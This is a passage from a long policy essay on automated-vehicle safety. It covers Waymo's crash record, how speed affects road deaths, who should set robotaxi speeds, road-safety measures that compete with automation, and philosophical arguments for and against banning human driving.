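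Waymo has since reduced crashes by far more than a third. The best comparison is the 81% cut in injury crashes that Teoh and colleagues found, since the 2020 study sampled crashes that brought an ambulance. Waymo also achieved this on roads where human drivers could still hit its cars, whereas the study assumed there were no human drivers.

The result fits the study's warning better than it first appears to. Waymo's cars do not take the risks that ordinary drivers take, and they ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often. Waymo's record can't show how safe cars would be if a company let them speed and tailgate.

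### What five miles an hour is worth

Suppose an automated car has ten miles to go. At a steady 30 mph the trip takes 20 minutes, and at 25 mph it takes 24. By an old rule of thumb, deaths vary with the fourth power of average speed, so the slower trip carries

(25 ÷ 30)⁴ ≈ 0.48

of the risk, a cut of 52% for four minutes.

Researchers have since refined the rule. Campolettano, Kusano and Victor (2025), in *Potential Safety Benefits Associated with Speed Limit Compliance*, use a formula from Rune Elvik, the critic of Vision Zero. In it, risk depends on how many kilometres an hour traffic slows by, and not on the ratio of the two speeds. If average speed falls by *d* km/h, deaths fall to

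e^(−0.08 × *d*)

of their old level. Five miles an hour is about 8 km/h, which gives 0.53, or 47% fewer deaths. The same formula uses 0.06 for serious injuries and 0.04 for slight ones, which would fall by 38% and 28%.

On city streets, the old fourth-power rule is still close to Elvik's formula. The power that matches the formula at any speed is 0.08 times that speed in km/h, or 3.9 at 30 mph and 3.2 at 25 mph. The two differ more on freeways, where slowing from 70 mph to 65 would cut deaths by 26% under the fourth-power rule and by 47% under Elvik's formula, which fits the data better at high speeds.

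Such a small change matters so much because it makes crashes both rarer and gentler. Imagine that a child runs out at just the distance at which a car doing 25 mph can stop. A car doing 30 mph that brakes equally hard from the same point is still moving at about 17 mph when it reaches her. (The difference between the squares of the two speeds is 275, and its square root is 16.6.)

It is less obvious whether the added safety is worth four minutes. At the national death rate, a ten-mile drive has about a 1 in 9 million chance of killing someone, and slowing down cuts that risk by 47%. At the official rate of 630,000 hours per life, the reduction is worth about two minutes. Counting injuries and damage raises its value to between three and a half and four minutes, so the choice is nearly even for a human driver under the official method.

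For an automated car, the same calculation favours speed. If the car is already 80% less dangerous than a human driver, the safety gained by going slower is worth less than a minute of travel time. The passenger still loses four minutes, or just under three if we count an hour in an automated car as 30% less of a burden. This assumes, as a guess, that speed changes an automated car's remaining risk in the same proportion as it changes a human driver's. But in general, the safer a vehicle is, the less there is to gain from slowing it down.

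### How current cars choose

Waymo's policy is to keep to the posted speed limit, though its cars drive more slowly near construction and may slightly exceed the limit to change lanes, according to Sherwood News' *To speed or not to speed?*. Waymo kept this policy when it opened freeway rides to the public, allowing exceptions only "for safety purposes in extraordinary circumstances", as quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Will Finally Let Its Cars Take The Freeway*.

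Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit, unlike many of the drivers around them. Campolettano and colleagues, who all work for Waymo, used the cars' sensors to record the speeds of other vehicles in Phoenix and San Francisco on two dry weekdays in September 2024. They counted only oncoming vehicles, because a driver stuck behind a Waymo has to slow down. Depending on the type of road, between 33% and 49% of drivers were speeding. The researchers estimate that if everyone kept to the limit as Waymo's cars do, deaths on the two cities' surface streets would fall by 30%, or 82 a year. The estimate leaves out everything else the cars do differently, so keeping to the limit could account for a good part of their safety record.

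Speed is only one part of driving style, and Waymo's cars have become bolder in other respects. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (The Wall Street Journal, December 2025) reported that the company had been trying to make its cars more "confidently assertive". People had seen them change lanes abruptly and make illegal U-turns, according to *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (KRWG, 2025), an interview with the Journal's reporter. One San Francisco resident told the Journal that she didn't want to be stuck behind a Waymo making a full stop on an empty street, but also didn't entirely trust it to judge when a rolling stop was safe.

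Wilkins, writing in Futurism, thinks the change weakens Waymo's best argument, its safety. It is too early to tell from the crash figures. Waymo's totals to June 2026 are still excellent, but they combine several years of driving, so a modest decline in safety since the change would be hard to see.

Videos described by Sherwood News show Tesla's robotaxis going five or more miles an hour over the limit, which Tesla enthusiasts defend as matching the traffic. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" is only driver assistance, despite its name. According to the Model Y manual, owners can set the percentage by which this system may exceed the detected limit to match traffic.

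PAVE said in 2020 that no developer had hinted at such an option. A speed setting in a supervised car doesn't strictly contradict that, since someone is still at the wheel, but it shows that a company will offer speed as a preference when customers want it. Drivers remain liable for the speed they choose. TechRadar's *'I wasn't driving'* reports that owners received speeding tickets while using the system and that police in Colorado released a video to warn others.

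NHTSA has begun examining both products. In October 2025 it opened an investigation of about 2.88 million Teslas with the supervised system, after reports that cars using it had run red lights and driven into oncoming lanes (Sina, *288万辆特斯拉被调查*, 2026, in Chinese). A year later it took up a petition about the robotaxis, which have no driver. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the petitioner alleges that they exceed the speed limit in active school zones and supplied links to three videos. The petition covers roughly 1,000 vehicles, and the file lists no crashes or injuries. NHTSA has agreed only to decide whether to open a full investigation.

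### When caution does harm

A slow car can be dangerous if everyone else is fast. *Waymo's Highway Launch*, from the newsletter Road to Autonomy, argues that a car holding 65 mph in traffic doing 75 to 80 is "a rolling obstacle" that forces others to brake and change lanes. It cites data collected by a researcher named Solomon on how crashes vary with the gap between a car's speed and the speed of the traffic. Such data need careful handling, since some cars are slow only because they are turning or braking for a hazard that has already appeared.

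At least one crash of the kind the newsletter warns about has happened. In May 2024, just before 1 a.m., a car hit a Waymo from behind on a Los Angeles freeway with a 65 mph limit. Waymo said the other driver was going about 86 mph, according to The Machine Record's *A speeding car struck a Waymo vehicle in autonomous mode from behind*. The Waymo's test driver and the other driver had mild to moderate injuries. The difference in speed would have been smaller if the Waymo had been going 75 mph, but a driver going 86 mph at that hour is a danger to anyone on the road.

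The evidence from city streets is better, and it counts against the worry that caution invites rear-end crashes. Other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than they ran into the back of human-driven ones, according to Teoh and colleagues. The Waymo is the car that gets hit in most of its rear-end crashes, but that share is high mainly because Waymo's cars so rarely hit anyone in front. The study covered no freeways, where differences in speed are larger and Waymo has no comparable record.

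Automated cars that stop are a more common nuisance than ones that drive slowly. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for at least two minutes almost 1,600 times, though nearly all of them drove on without anyone coming to retrieve them. Each stop was cautious from the passenger's point of view, but part of the case for more assertive driving is that hesitation shifts the burden onto whoever is stuck behind.

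Driving more slowly can also lead to more deaths if it sends customers back to ordinary cars. Suppose automated cars cut the risk of death by 80%. If they all went 5 mph slower, Elvik's formula suggests that the cut would rise to about 89%. That gain would disappear if more than about a tenth of their driving went back to ordinary cars. Waymo grew early on even though its rides took twice as long as Uber's, which suggests that riders will tolerate much slower trips. People comparing an automated car with their own might be less patient.

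### Who should set the speed

The passenger is the natural first candidate to choose the car's speed, since it's her time. Experience with driver assistance suggests she would often choose to speed. An IIHS study found that drivers sped 77% of the time without assistance and 95% of the time when adaptive cruise control held the speed they had set. CleanTechnica's *IIHS Dishonestly Using Speed Limits To Bash ADAS* (2021) reports these figures but disputes what they mean, arguing that the posted limit is a poor measure of safe speed.

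A passenger's preference could reasonably decide the car's speed if she were the only person at risk, but pedestrians are at risk too. They get none of the saved minutes, and a crash at a given speed is more dangerous for them than for people inside a car. That is why Tingvall and Haworth wanted lower limits where cars could hit pedestrians than where they could only hit each other. Phil Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Sherwood News that asking which robotaxi is safer for its rider is the wrong question because it leaves out pedestrians.

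A resident's claim can be compared with a passenger's using invented numbers. A one-mile street carries 20,000 cars a day, all driven by people, and 1,000 residents cross it regularly. If traffic does 30 mph instead of 25, each car saves 24 seconds, and someone who commutes along the street both ways saves about 3.3 hours a year. At the national death rate, the extra speed causes about 0.04 deaths a year. If half of those deaths are among the residents, each resident faces an added yearly risk of death of about 1 in 53,000, and avoiding that risk is worth 12 hours of their time at the official rate. The resident has a much stronger complaint than the commuter, even though the commuters together save about twice as many hours as the lives are worth.

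If automated cars that are 80% safer replace the drivers, the resident's claim drops to 2.4 hours. The commuter's drops to about 2.3, because she minds the time less, so the two claims are roughly equal. On a street with fewer residents, or with a school on it, the people on foot would still have the stronger claim.

There is some case for letting a very safe car drive faster than people should, but I don't think its maker should make that decision. The company collects fares from passengers who like quick trips, while residents of the streets it uses have no contract with it and can't switch to a competitor. Koopman also points out that tickets and jail deter human drivers but not a computer, and asks whether we want computers "to put other lives at risk" in order to break traffic rules. A company that wants its cars to go 30 mph on a 25 mph street can show the city its crash record and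 ask for a higher limit, and residents can object.

The law is better than the company or the passenger at setting a maximum speed, because it is the only one of them that pedestrians can influence by voting. It is much worse at setting the right speed from moment to moment. Koopman notes that the appropriate speed changes with the weather and the road, but a posted limit is the same in clear weather and in fog. IIHS wants automated cars to go slower than a human driver would where there are many pedestrians or visibility is poor, and only the company can program that. A regulator can check the speeds the cars record without having to set a speed for every street in advance.

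As Norcross argued from speed limits, people already accept deaths in exchange for faster roads, but they accepted only the posted limit, or at most the habit of going a little over it. Moran (2025), a planning scholar and San Francisco resident, argues in *Waymo May Finally Teach Americans the Speed Limit* that speeding within the margin that enforcement tolerates has become the norm. Crash counts don't measure the benefit Moran sees in a car that keeps to the limit, whose presence is "genuinely anxiety-reducing" for people on the sidewalk or in the bike lane.

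Automated cars that speed to match traffic encourage other drivers to speed, while a large fleet that keeps to the limit slows everyone behind it. The case for matching traffic is strongest on freeways, where there are no pedestrians and the danger comes from differences in speed. A state could publish a rule letting automated cars on freeways go a few miles an hour over the limit when the surrounding traffic is faster, and withdraw it if rear-end crashes didn't fall. Passengers could still ask the car to go slower without anyone's permission.

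## Would other measures save more lives sooner?

Someone can value lives far above time and still think automated driving deserves no special priority. If the aim is to prevent deaths, public money, officials' attention and political effort should go wherever they prevent the most. A government that gave lives absolute priority would fund measures in order of the deaths each dollar prevents. The huge number of lives automated driving might eventually save isn't enough to justify giving it priority, because another measure might save more lives for the same effort, or save them sooner.

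### What other countries have achieved

Several rich countries have far lower road death rates than the United States without relying on automated driving. The table uses 2025 deaths per person from the European Transport Safety Council's *Ranking EU progress on road safety* (2026) and 2024 distances from the International Transport Forum's *Road Safety Annual Report 2025* (2025). The American figures are for 2025, and the British rate per mile leaves out Northern Ireland.

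| Country | Deaths per 100,000 people | Fewer US deaths a year at that rate | Deaths per 100 million miles | Fewer US deaths a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 10.8 | – | 1.10 | – |
| United Kingdom | 2.3 | 28,800 | 0.48 | 20,600 |
| Sweden | 1.9 | 30,200 | 0.42 | 22,700 |
| Norway | 1.9 | 30,200 | 0.31 | 26,500 |

The gap is wider per person than per mile because Americans drive about twice as far as people in the other three countries. At Norway's death rate per mile, 26,500 fewer Americans would die each year even if they drove as much as they do now. That is almost the same as the estimated 26,400 lives that automated cars would save if they did 90% of the driving.

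*US Roads Look a Lot Safer If You Use This Metric* (Zipper, 2026) suggests that the choice of measure matters. Americans are more than twice as likely per person to die on the road as Czechs or South Koreans, but the three countries are about equally dangerous per mile. Small countries' figures also vary from year to year. Norway had only 87 road deaths in 2024, and its rate per person was noticeably higher the following year. The gap between countries shows what is possible with human drivers, but it does not predict what any American policy would achieve.

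Other countries have also made large gains within a decade. Between 2014 and 2024, deaths fell by 47% in South Korea and 41% in Poland, while they rose by 20% in the United States, according to the International Transport Forum. If American deaths had fallen as fast as South Korea's, about 22,000 fewer people would have died in 2024. South Korea started from a worse position, which made the early gains easier. But the United States made hardly any progress over a similar period, with 1.08 deaths per 100 million miles in 2014 and 1.10 in 2025, according to NHTSA.

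Commitment doesn't guarantee results either. The European Union wants to halve road deaths by 2030, which required a cut of at least 31% between 2019 and 2025, but deaths fell by 15%.

### Slower traffic

Lower speeds would probably save the most lives soonest, because they affect every car on the road, including old ones. Slowing all American traffic by 2 mph would cut deaths by about 23%, or 8,300 a year, according to Elvik's formula linking deaths to average speed. It would also add about 7 billion hours a year to driving time, or four to five minutes a day for each driver. That is about 840,000 hours for each life saved, more than the 630,000 the official rate allows, but the change would probably pass the official test once injuries are counted.

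After 1987, the higher limit on rural interstates raised speeds by only about 2 mph. Elvik's formula would have predicted a 29% rise in deaths from that change, not far below the 35% that Ashenfelter and Greenstone measured.

Lowering speed limits would therefore save some lives, and enforcing them would save more. A 2010 Cochrane review of 35 studies of speed cameras found that crashes causing death or serious injury fell by 11% to 44% near the cameras. Some of that drop was probably chance, since authorities tend to install cameras where crashes have recently been frequent. Cameras work within months. Congress repealed the national speed limit in 1995, so states set their own limits. They also decide whether cities may use cameras, and some forbid them.

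Redesigning a street slows drivers down without relying on enforcement. London's 20 mph zones, which use speed humps and similar obstacles, cut casualties by 42%, according to a 2009 study in the BMJ. A city can rebuild one street in a season, but the United States has millions of miles of them. The European Transport Safety Council wants limits of 19 mph on urban roads and 43 mph on rural roads without a central barrier, which are close to Vision Zero's. Many American towns would find the rural limit harder to accept than the urban one.

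*Intelligent speed assistance* identifies the speed limit and warns the driver, or resists the accelerator, when the car exceeds it. The European Union has required it in new cars since July 2024, although drivers can switch it off. The United States has no such rule. On city streets like those of Phoenix and San Francisco, it could cut deaths by at most about 30%, the reduction Waymo's researchers expected from full compliance with speed limits, and only once nearly every car had it.

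Better public transport saves lives mainly by reducing driving. If Americans drove a tenth less at the same risk per mile, there would be about 3,700 fewer deaths a year, minus any extra deaths among people walking to the bus. Public transport is the slowest of the measures, because many Americans live where no bus could serve them well. Shill blames the law for part of that, including zoning rules that limit density and make developers provide parking. Automated cars may draw people away from public transport, since the chauffeured households in Sacramento largely stopped using it.

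### Safer cars with people driving them

*Automatic emergency braking* applies the brakes when the car detects an imminent collision and the driver doesn't react. In 2024 NHTSA required it on new cars and light trucks from September 2029. The agency expects the rule to save at least 360 lives and prevent 24,000 injuries a year, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), a law firm's history of the rule. The number of lives is small partly because about 90% of new cars already have some version of the technology. The rule requires a better version, which must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians in the dark.

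On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed giving large carmakers until September 2031 to meet its automatic emergency braking mandate. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* explains that in preliminary tests, cars from the 2025 model year had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in poor light. If the delay sets back every stage of adoption by two years, it will eventually lead to about 720 more deaths, the number the mandate would prevent in two years at full effect.

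Stopping drunk drivers would save many more lives. Charles Farmer, a researcher at IIHS, estimated that about 9,400 people a year would have survived in 2015–18 if no driver had been over the legal alcohol limit. His method allows for crashes that would have happened anyway. But if every new car had to have a device that detects alcohol and stops the car from moving, the savings would take 12 years to reach about 4,600 lives a year, according to IIHS's *Alcohol-detection systems could prevent more than a fourth of U.S. road fatalities* (2020). Automated cars that cut the risk of death by 80% would have to do about 16% of all American driving to save 4,600 lives a year.

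In November 2021 Congress ordered the government to issue a rule within three years requiring technology to prevent impaired driving. In January 2026 the House voted 268 to 164 against an amendment to cut off the rule's funding, according to Hoodline's *D.C. Pushes Car Kill Switch Plan* (2026). There is still no rule, and NHTSA gives no date for one in its report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026). The agency says that nobody sells a device that accurately detects drunk drivers without requiring them to do anything.

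Accuracy is a serious obstacle, because Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year and drive drunk on perhaps 127 million of them. A device that gave the right answer on 99.9% of trips, whoever was driving, would block nearly all the drunk trips, but also about 227 million sober ones. NHTSA puts the errors at "millions to tens of millions", which makes sense only if the device is more than 99.9% accurate for drivers who have drunk nothing. Even then, a car that wrongly refuses to start could strand someone who needs to get to hospital.

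Police can act without waiting for the device. Lithuania halved its drink-driving deaths between 2020 and 2024 with tougher penalties and wider use of contactless breathalysers, according to the European Transport Safety Council. The Reason Foundation argues in *Examining ignition kill switch mandates for technology that isn’t ready* that the device is not the most cost-effective way to tackle impaired driving.

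### Sooner or more?

The other measures would mostly save lives sooner, while automated driving might eventually save more. How much this matters depends on the timetable. Suppose, with invented figures, that a package of ordinary measures saves 5,000 lives a year starting next year. Automated driving saves almost nobody for ten years, then its savings rise evenly over 30 years to 26,400 a year. The ordinary measures stay ahead in total lives saved until the 28th year. Someone who could have only one, counted every life equally whenever it was saved, and looked far enough ahead would choose automation, unless she doubted that automated cars would ever do most of the driving.

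Automation and other safety measures can usually be pursued together, though each makes the other less valuable. If the United States reached Britain's death rate per mile, about 16,000 people would die each year. On the same assumptions, automated cars would then save about 11,500 lives a year instead of 26,400. Doing both would leave about 4,500 deaths a year, compared with more than 10,000 under automation alone.

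### "We have tried the alternatives"

Supporters of automated driving reply that these measures have been available for decades and Americans have resisted them. People dislike slower traffic because it takes up their time, so a technology that saves lives without slowing anyone down has a better chance of being adopted.

There is some evidence that people prefer safety measures that don't slow them down. In a Johns Hopkins survey described in IIHS's *The ultimate solution to impaired driving is in reach*, 65% of respondents wanted impairment prevention as standard on new vehicles, and it was far more popular than speed limiters. An impairment device that works doesn't affect sober drivers, while a speed limiter slows most drivers down. The higher speed limits of 1987 also suggest this preference.

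But the reply explains less than it seems to. Emergency braking doesn't make trips longer, and the rule requiring it is still delayed because carmakers object. Their trade association called NHTSA's refusal to weaken the rule "disastrous" and said it would make cars more expensive and frustrate drivers. South Koreans and Poles presumably dislike driving slowly as much as Americans do, yet road deaths in both countries fell by at least two-fifths in a decade.

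The reply that Americans won't accept slower roads is also awkward for anybody who says that lives come first. The prediction may be right, and an engineer at Waymo can reasonably take it as given, since she has no control over speed limits. A legislator who votes against slower roads can't, because she is part of the opposition. If she refuses speed cameras to spare drivers a few minutes and then promotes automated cars in the name of saving lives, she is putting time ahead of lives in at least one of those decisions.

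### Private money and public attention

The second reply is that investors pay for automated driving, so it takes nothing from other measures. This is mostly right about money. If Waymo's owner, Alphabet, had not spent billions on robotaxis, it would not have spent them on roundabouts. Much of that money was invested because passengers will pay for a comfortable ride, so demand for convenience helps finance whatever lives the cars save. The objection then applies only to public subsidies, and a government that merely permits the cars gives up very little.

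Regulators have limited time, and the same agency writes the rules for automated cars and for all other cars. In June 2026 the U.S. Department of Transportation proposed dropping the requirement for a brake pedal in highly automated cars, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. That proposal might help the cars spread, but it takes up time officials could spend on a test for detecting drunk drivers. Cities face less of a conflict because the engineers who redesign streets don't usually license robotaxis.

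A third reply holds that automated cars need no change in drivers' behaviour. Speed limits and drink-driving laws depend on millions of people obeying them every day, while software follows its rules every time. This gives automated cars an advantage over such laws, but not over emergency braking or speed humps, which also work on careless drivers. And automated cars do require a large change in behaviour, because people have to stop driving. A robotaxi helps a drunk man leaving a bar only if one is available and he chooses it over his own car. An alcohol detector would stop him from driving home but give him no other way to get there, so the two would work better together.

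### Is automation an excuse for delay?

Campaigners worry that hopes for automated driving give governments a reason to delay other safety measures. In Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026), the group's president, Cathy Chase, calls the delay to the automatic emergency braking rule "particularly confounding" when the government is also fast-tracking automated cars, which rely on automatic braking.

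Other safety measures besides the braking rule have been delayed or eased. NHTSA postponed adding pedestrian braking and other features to its new-car safety ratings from the 2026 to the 2027 model year, as Shepardson (2025) reported for Reuters. It also eased its new rules on seat-belt reminders, according to the law firm Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), which also covers that year's moves towards wider use of automated cars.

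The causes look more ordinary than the campaigners fear, though the timing fits their worry. In all three cases carmakers had asked for relief. They began petitioning against the braking rule in June 2024 and went to court in January 2025. NHTSA justifies the extension by citing the limits of current technology, and doesn't suggest that automated cars will make the rule unnecessary. An administration that likes lighter regulation would probably have helped the industry on both fronts even if the two were unrelated. I would be more worried if officials started citing future robotaxis as a reason not to build a median barrier.

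The prospect of automated cars would be a bad reason to delay other safety measures even if the cars succeed. Americans will buy about 32 million new vehicles during the two extra years carmakers would get, and people will still be driving many of them in the late 2040s. More than half of road deaths in the countries the International Transport Forum compares happen on rural roads, where robotaxis are likely to arrive last. A barrier or a better braking system would protect people there until automated cars arrived, and would then protect the passengers of those cars too.

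## If lives come first, should people stop driving themselves?

If automated cars become much safer than human drivers, the people still driving will be the main danger on the road. In 2015 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, predicted that the switch to automated cars would take about 20 years and could end with the law forbidding people to drive. *Should we expect a ban on human drivers?* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2015) quotes him objecting to letting a person control "a two-ton death machine". A ban would take away some freedom as well as some convenience, so someone can rank lives far above a quicker commute and still refuse to rank them above the freedom to drive.

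### The argument against human driving

The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard made the best-known case against human driving in 2017. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People may have a right to risk their own lives, but they have a much weaker right to endanger others who haven't agreed to it.
2. The public tolerates the dangers of driving because people need to travel, and resents dangers that travel doesn't require. Its support for drink-driving laws shows this.
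3. Once automated cars endanger other people less than human drivers do, nobody needs to take the wheel in order to travel.
4. Anyone who takes the wheel after that endangers others unnecessarily, and the law should forbid it.

Sparrow and Howard hold that selling automated cars is unethical until they are safer than human drivers. Once they are safer, a human driver would be "the moral equivalent of a drunk robot". Sparrow and Howard expect lawsuits to create pressure for a ban on human driving. An injured pedestrian could sue a driver who took over from a safer computer, or the carmaker for fitting a steering wheel.

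Bhargava and Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, give a stricter version, slightly condensed here:

1. If two ways of achieving something are equally available, about as effective and about as costly, people must not use the one that puts others at a significantly higher risk of death or injury.
2. Driving an ordinary car puts others at a significantly higher risk than riding in an automated one.
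3. An automated car serves the purposes of travel at least as well.
4. So once automated cars are as easy to get and cost about the same, people must stop driving ordinary ones.

They would count even a 5% or 10% higher risk as significant when it applies to a large population. They defend the opening premise with the example of drunk driving, which they think is wrong because a drunk driver could reach the same place with less danger to others by accepting a modest inconvenience, such as waiting or finding a lift. Taking an automated car would usually be less trouble than either.

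The argument needs only a weak priority for lives. Nobody has to give up a trip or pay more than a modest price, so people can accept it even if they think enough hours of saved time outweigh a life. Absolute priority would require drivers to switch whatever the price, and then to give up pleasure trips too, because an automated car can still kill someone.

### Do the conditions hold in 2026?

Bhargava and Berkey's conclusion depends on four conditions about price, availability, usefulness and safety. Most of these conditions are still unmet, although robotaxis now operate in about 15 American metropolitan areas, according to Herger's *Why We're Developing Self-Driving Cars—and Often Forget the Reasons* (2026).

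| Condition | December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Automated cars are as easy to get as ordinary ones | No. Nobody can buy one, and most of the country has no robotaxis. |
| They cost about the same | No, compared with driving a car one already owns. Nearly, compared with Uber. |
| They serve people's purposes as well and as reliably | Partly, within the areas that robotaxis cover. |
| They endanger other people less | Very probably for Waymo on city streets. Nobody knows for most other fleets, or for rural roads. |

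The average American driver makes about 870 trips a year. At Waymo's average San Francisco fare of $19.69, taking a robotaxi for every trip would cost about $17,000 a year, far more than a modest extra cost for most people. Bhargava and Berkey also define an automated car as one that can drive itself everywhere (Level 5), and no such car exists.

But their principle applies to single trips too, and it may already matter to people hailing a ride in San Francisco, where a Waymo costs about $2 more than an Uber and takes two and a half minutes longer to arrive. That is a small sacrifice for a well-paid engineer, though perhaps not for a cleaner on her way to work, and Bhargava and Berkey accept that the duty varies with income. If Waymo's cars are safer than Uber's drivers, the engineer should take the Waymo. However, the published figures compare Waymo with drivers in general, so they don't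 show whether its cars are safer than Uber's drivers.

### Is a sober driver like a drunk one?

The comparison with drunk driving exaggerates the danger of sober drivers. IIHS attributes 9,400 deaths a year to drivers over the alcohol limit. With an estimated 127 million drunk trips, that is about one death per 13,500 trips, compared with about one per 8 million for all other trips. A drunk trip is therefore about 600 times as deadly. Surveys surely miss many drunk trips, but even if there were ten times as many, each would still be about 60 times as deadly as a sober one. A sober driver is only about five times as dangerous as an automated car that cuts the risk by 80%.

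Bhargava and Berkey reply that the two risks needn't be the same size, because the wrong lies in refusing a safer option that requires so little sacrifice. That is plausible as a moral claim, but the law has never imposed such a duty. Most states license teenagers, despite their higher crash risk, and let people drive after a glass of wine, which adds some risk to others for a small pleasure. They prosecute drivers for drinking only above a set level of alcohol.

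Seat-belt laws also differ from compulsory automation in that they mainly protect the person wearing the belt. Interfering with people for their own good is usually harder to justify than protecting others, but states passed these laws anyway, probably because buckling up takes a second and requires no other sacrifice. Compulsory automation has a stronger justification because it would protect pedestrians and other travellers, but it would end an activity that millions of people enjoy or take pride in.

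The closest precedent is the driving licence, which states already refuse to people who can't see well enough, however careful they are. North Dakota University System's *A Duty to Use Autonomous Vehicles?* suggests that the case for a duty is strongest for people who are much more dangerous than average at the wheel, such as drunk drivers and people with certain medical conditions.

A policy aimed at the riskiest drivers could save many lives while leaving most people free to drive. Suppose again that a tenth of drivers cause half of all deaths. Moving only that tenth into cars that are 80% safer would save about 14,700 lives a year, half as many as moving everyone. Nobody can identify exactly that tenth in advance, but courts could start by requiring people convicted of drunk driving to use automated cars, which would still let them get to work.

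### From a personal duty to a ban

Neither pair of philosophers wants to ban human driving immediately. Bhargava and Berkey would stop the production and sale of new ordinary cars for public roads once their four conditions hold, but let people keep buying and driving used ones for a time. Before that, governments could subsidise automated cars, tax ordinary ones or buy old ones back. Sparrow and Howard suggest that new cars should have no manual controls, or that nobody should manually drive a car on public roads if it can drive itself.

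Bhargava and Berkey compare a ban on human driving with compulsory vaccination. Someone who refuses a vaccine weakens the protection of everyone else, and they think someone who refuses an automated car does the same, because the cars work better when they can coordinate. They cite European Commission estimates that automated cars would save 1,100 American lives a year if they made up 10% of vehicles, 9,600 at 50% and 21,700 at 90%. Going from 50% to 90% would therefore save 12,100 more lives a year, compared with 8,500 for going from 10% to 50%. They think the case for the ban is stronger than the case for compulsory vaccination, since nobody has to accept an injection or a new kind of risk.

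The numbers depend on cars that communicate with one another, but Waymo's cars avoid crashes without this, in traffic full of human drivers. If that continues, most of the benefit will come without a ban on human driving. If people chose automated cars for 90% of all driving, and these cut the risk of death by 80%, banning the remaining human driving would save about 2,900 more lives a year at the 2025 death toll, a tenth of the total benefit. The figure would be higher if the people who refused to switch were reckless drivers.

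A careful driver might object that she is safer than an automated car. Sparrow and Howard accept that this could be true of the first ones, but they expect engineers to close the gap quickly. In the example where a tenth of drivers cause half the deaths, a car 80% safer than the average driver would be 64% safer than the other nine-tenths are on average.

### The German Ethics Commission

The German government considered compulsory automation before automated cars were on sale. Its transport minister appointed an ethics commission, which first met in September 2016 under Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. The 14 members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a Catholic bishop, executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, and the heads of the country's main motoring club and consumer federation. Their report, *Automated and Connected Driving*, set out 20 rules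 in June 2017.

Under the opening rules, the primary purpose of automated transport is to make all road users safer, and greater mobility is a further purpose. Protecting individuals takes precedence over "all other utilitarian considerations". The state may license automated cars only if they promise a *positive balance of risks*, meaning "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". If they do, unavoidable remaining risks are no reason to keep the cars off the road.

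The positive balance is a minimum standard. The commission asks how much safer than human drivers the cars must be before society will accept them, but doesn't give a figure. It expects improvement to continue after licensing, since the objective is to reduce harm until there is none. Cars should drive defensively and endanger pedestrians and cyclists as little as possible.

Other rules limit how the cars may protect people. In an unavoidable crash, saving a human life comes before saving property or animals, and the software must not choose between people by age, sex or health. It may follow a general policy of reducing the number of injuries, but it must not sacrifice people who had no part in creating the risk. The members couldn't fully agree on what a car should do when it can't save everyone already in immediate danger.

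The commission says that introducing automated cars "may be socially and ethically mandated" if they can reduce harm, but that forcing people to use them is "ethically questionable" if it turns a person into a mere part of a network. It adds that compulsion "cannot be justified solely by the general enhancement of safety", because freedom includes the freedom not to use a technology. It counts the enjoyment of driving among the things people would lose. It writes that "There is no ethical rule that always places safety before freedom", and leaves such decisions to democratic lawmaking.

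### Is the German code consistent?

When the commission puts protecting people above everything else, it is best read as ranking protection above *utilitarian* considerations, such as time, comfort and profit, which planners can add up across the population. Freedom isn't one of these, so the commission can let it limit protection without contradicting itself. The commission bases its rules on respect for individuals, which covers both their safety and their freedom to run their own lives, and it says the purpose of regulation is to promote both. On this reading, a company can't trade a pedestrian's safety for a faster commute, but parliament may have to balance that safety against the driver's freedom.

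A ban on human driving would also need a stronger justification than licensing rules for automated cars, because it would restrict citizens' personal freedom. Licensing rules bind companies and officials, who have no personal freedom at stake when they put a machine on the road. Someone can therefore consistently demand that automated cars be safer than human drivers and still let people drive.

This reading makes the code consistent, but the commission's defence of human driving is still weak in one respect. The commission mostly objects to paternalism, where the state restricts citizens for their own supposed good, and even says that people must keep the right to drive when tired. But a tired driver may kill somebody else, and Sparrow and Howard's argument is entirely about that person. The commission's own rule against sacrificing people who didn't create the risk seems to support protecting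 that person too.

The commission also uses the vaccination comparison, but for a different purpose. It argues that software designed to minimise injuries is acceptable if it reduces everyone's risk equally, because the design was in everyone's interest beforehand, including those it later harms. By the same reasoning, a ban on human driving that made everyone safer would be in everyone's interest as far as safety goes. The commission can still say that people have other interests and that safety alone, as it put it, isn't enough. It leaves parliament to decide how much more would be needed to justify a ban.

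### Freedom and the pleasure of driving

A ban on human driving would take away the freedom to steer, but it need not reduce the freedom to travel. According to Engineering Ethics Blog (2019), the car let Americans, especially women, go where they wanted without bothering about train schedules, and there is no obvious reason why a robotic chauffeur would limit that. People who can't drive would gain the freedom to travel that drivers already have.

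People could still lose some of their freedom to travel if a company or government could track every trip or refuse certain destinations. The German commission thought that gains in safety and convenience could not justify total surveillance of road users. These risks are a reason to limit data collection and central control, and governments could do that whether or not they allowed human driving.

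Many people value the freedom to drive themselves for its own sake. *Driving Into the Future* describes the satisfaction of controlling one's own destiny on the open highway. Bhargava and Berkey consider losing this pleasure a modest sacrifice, and point out that enthusiasts could still drive on private tracks. Müller and Gogoll (2020), in *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?*, also support banning manual driving from regular traffic, but propose a compromise for people who love driving.

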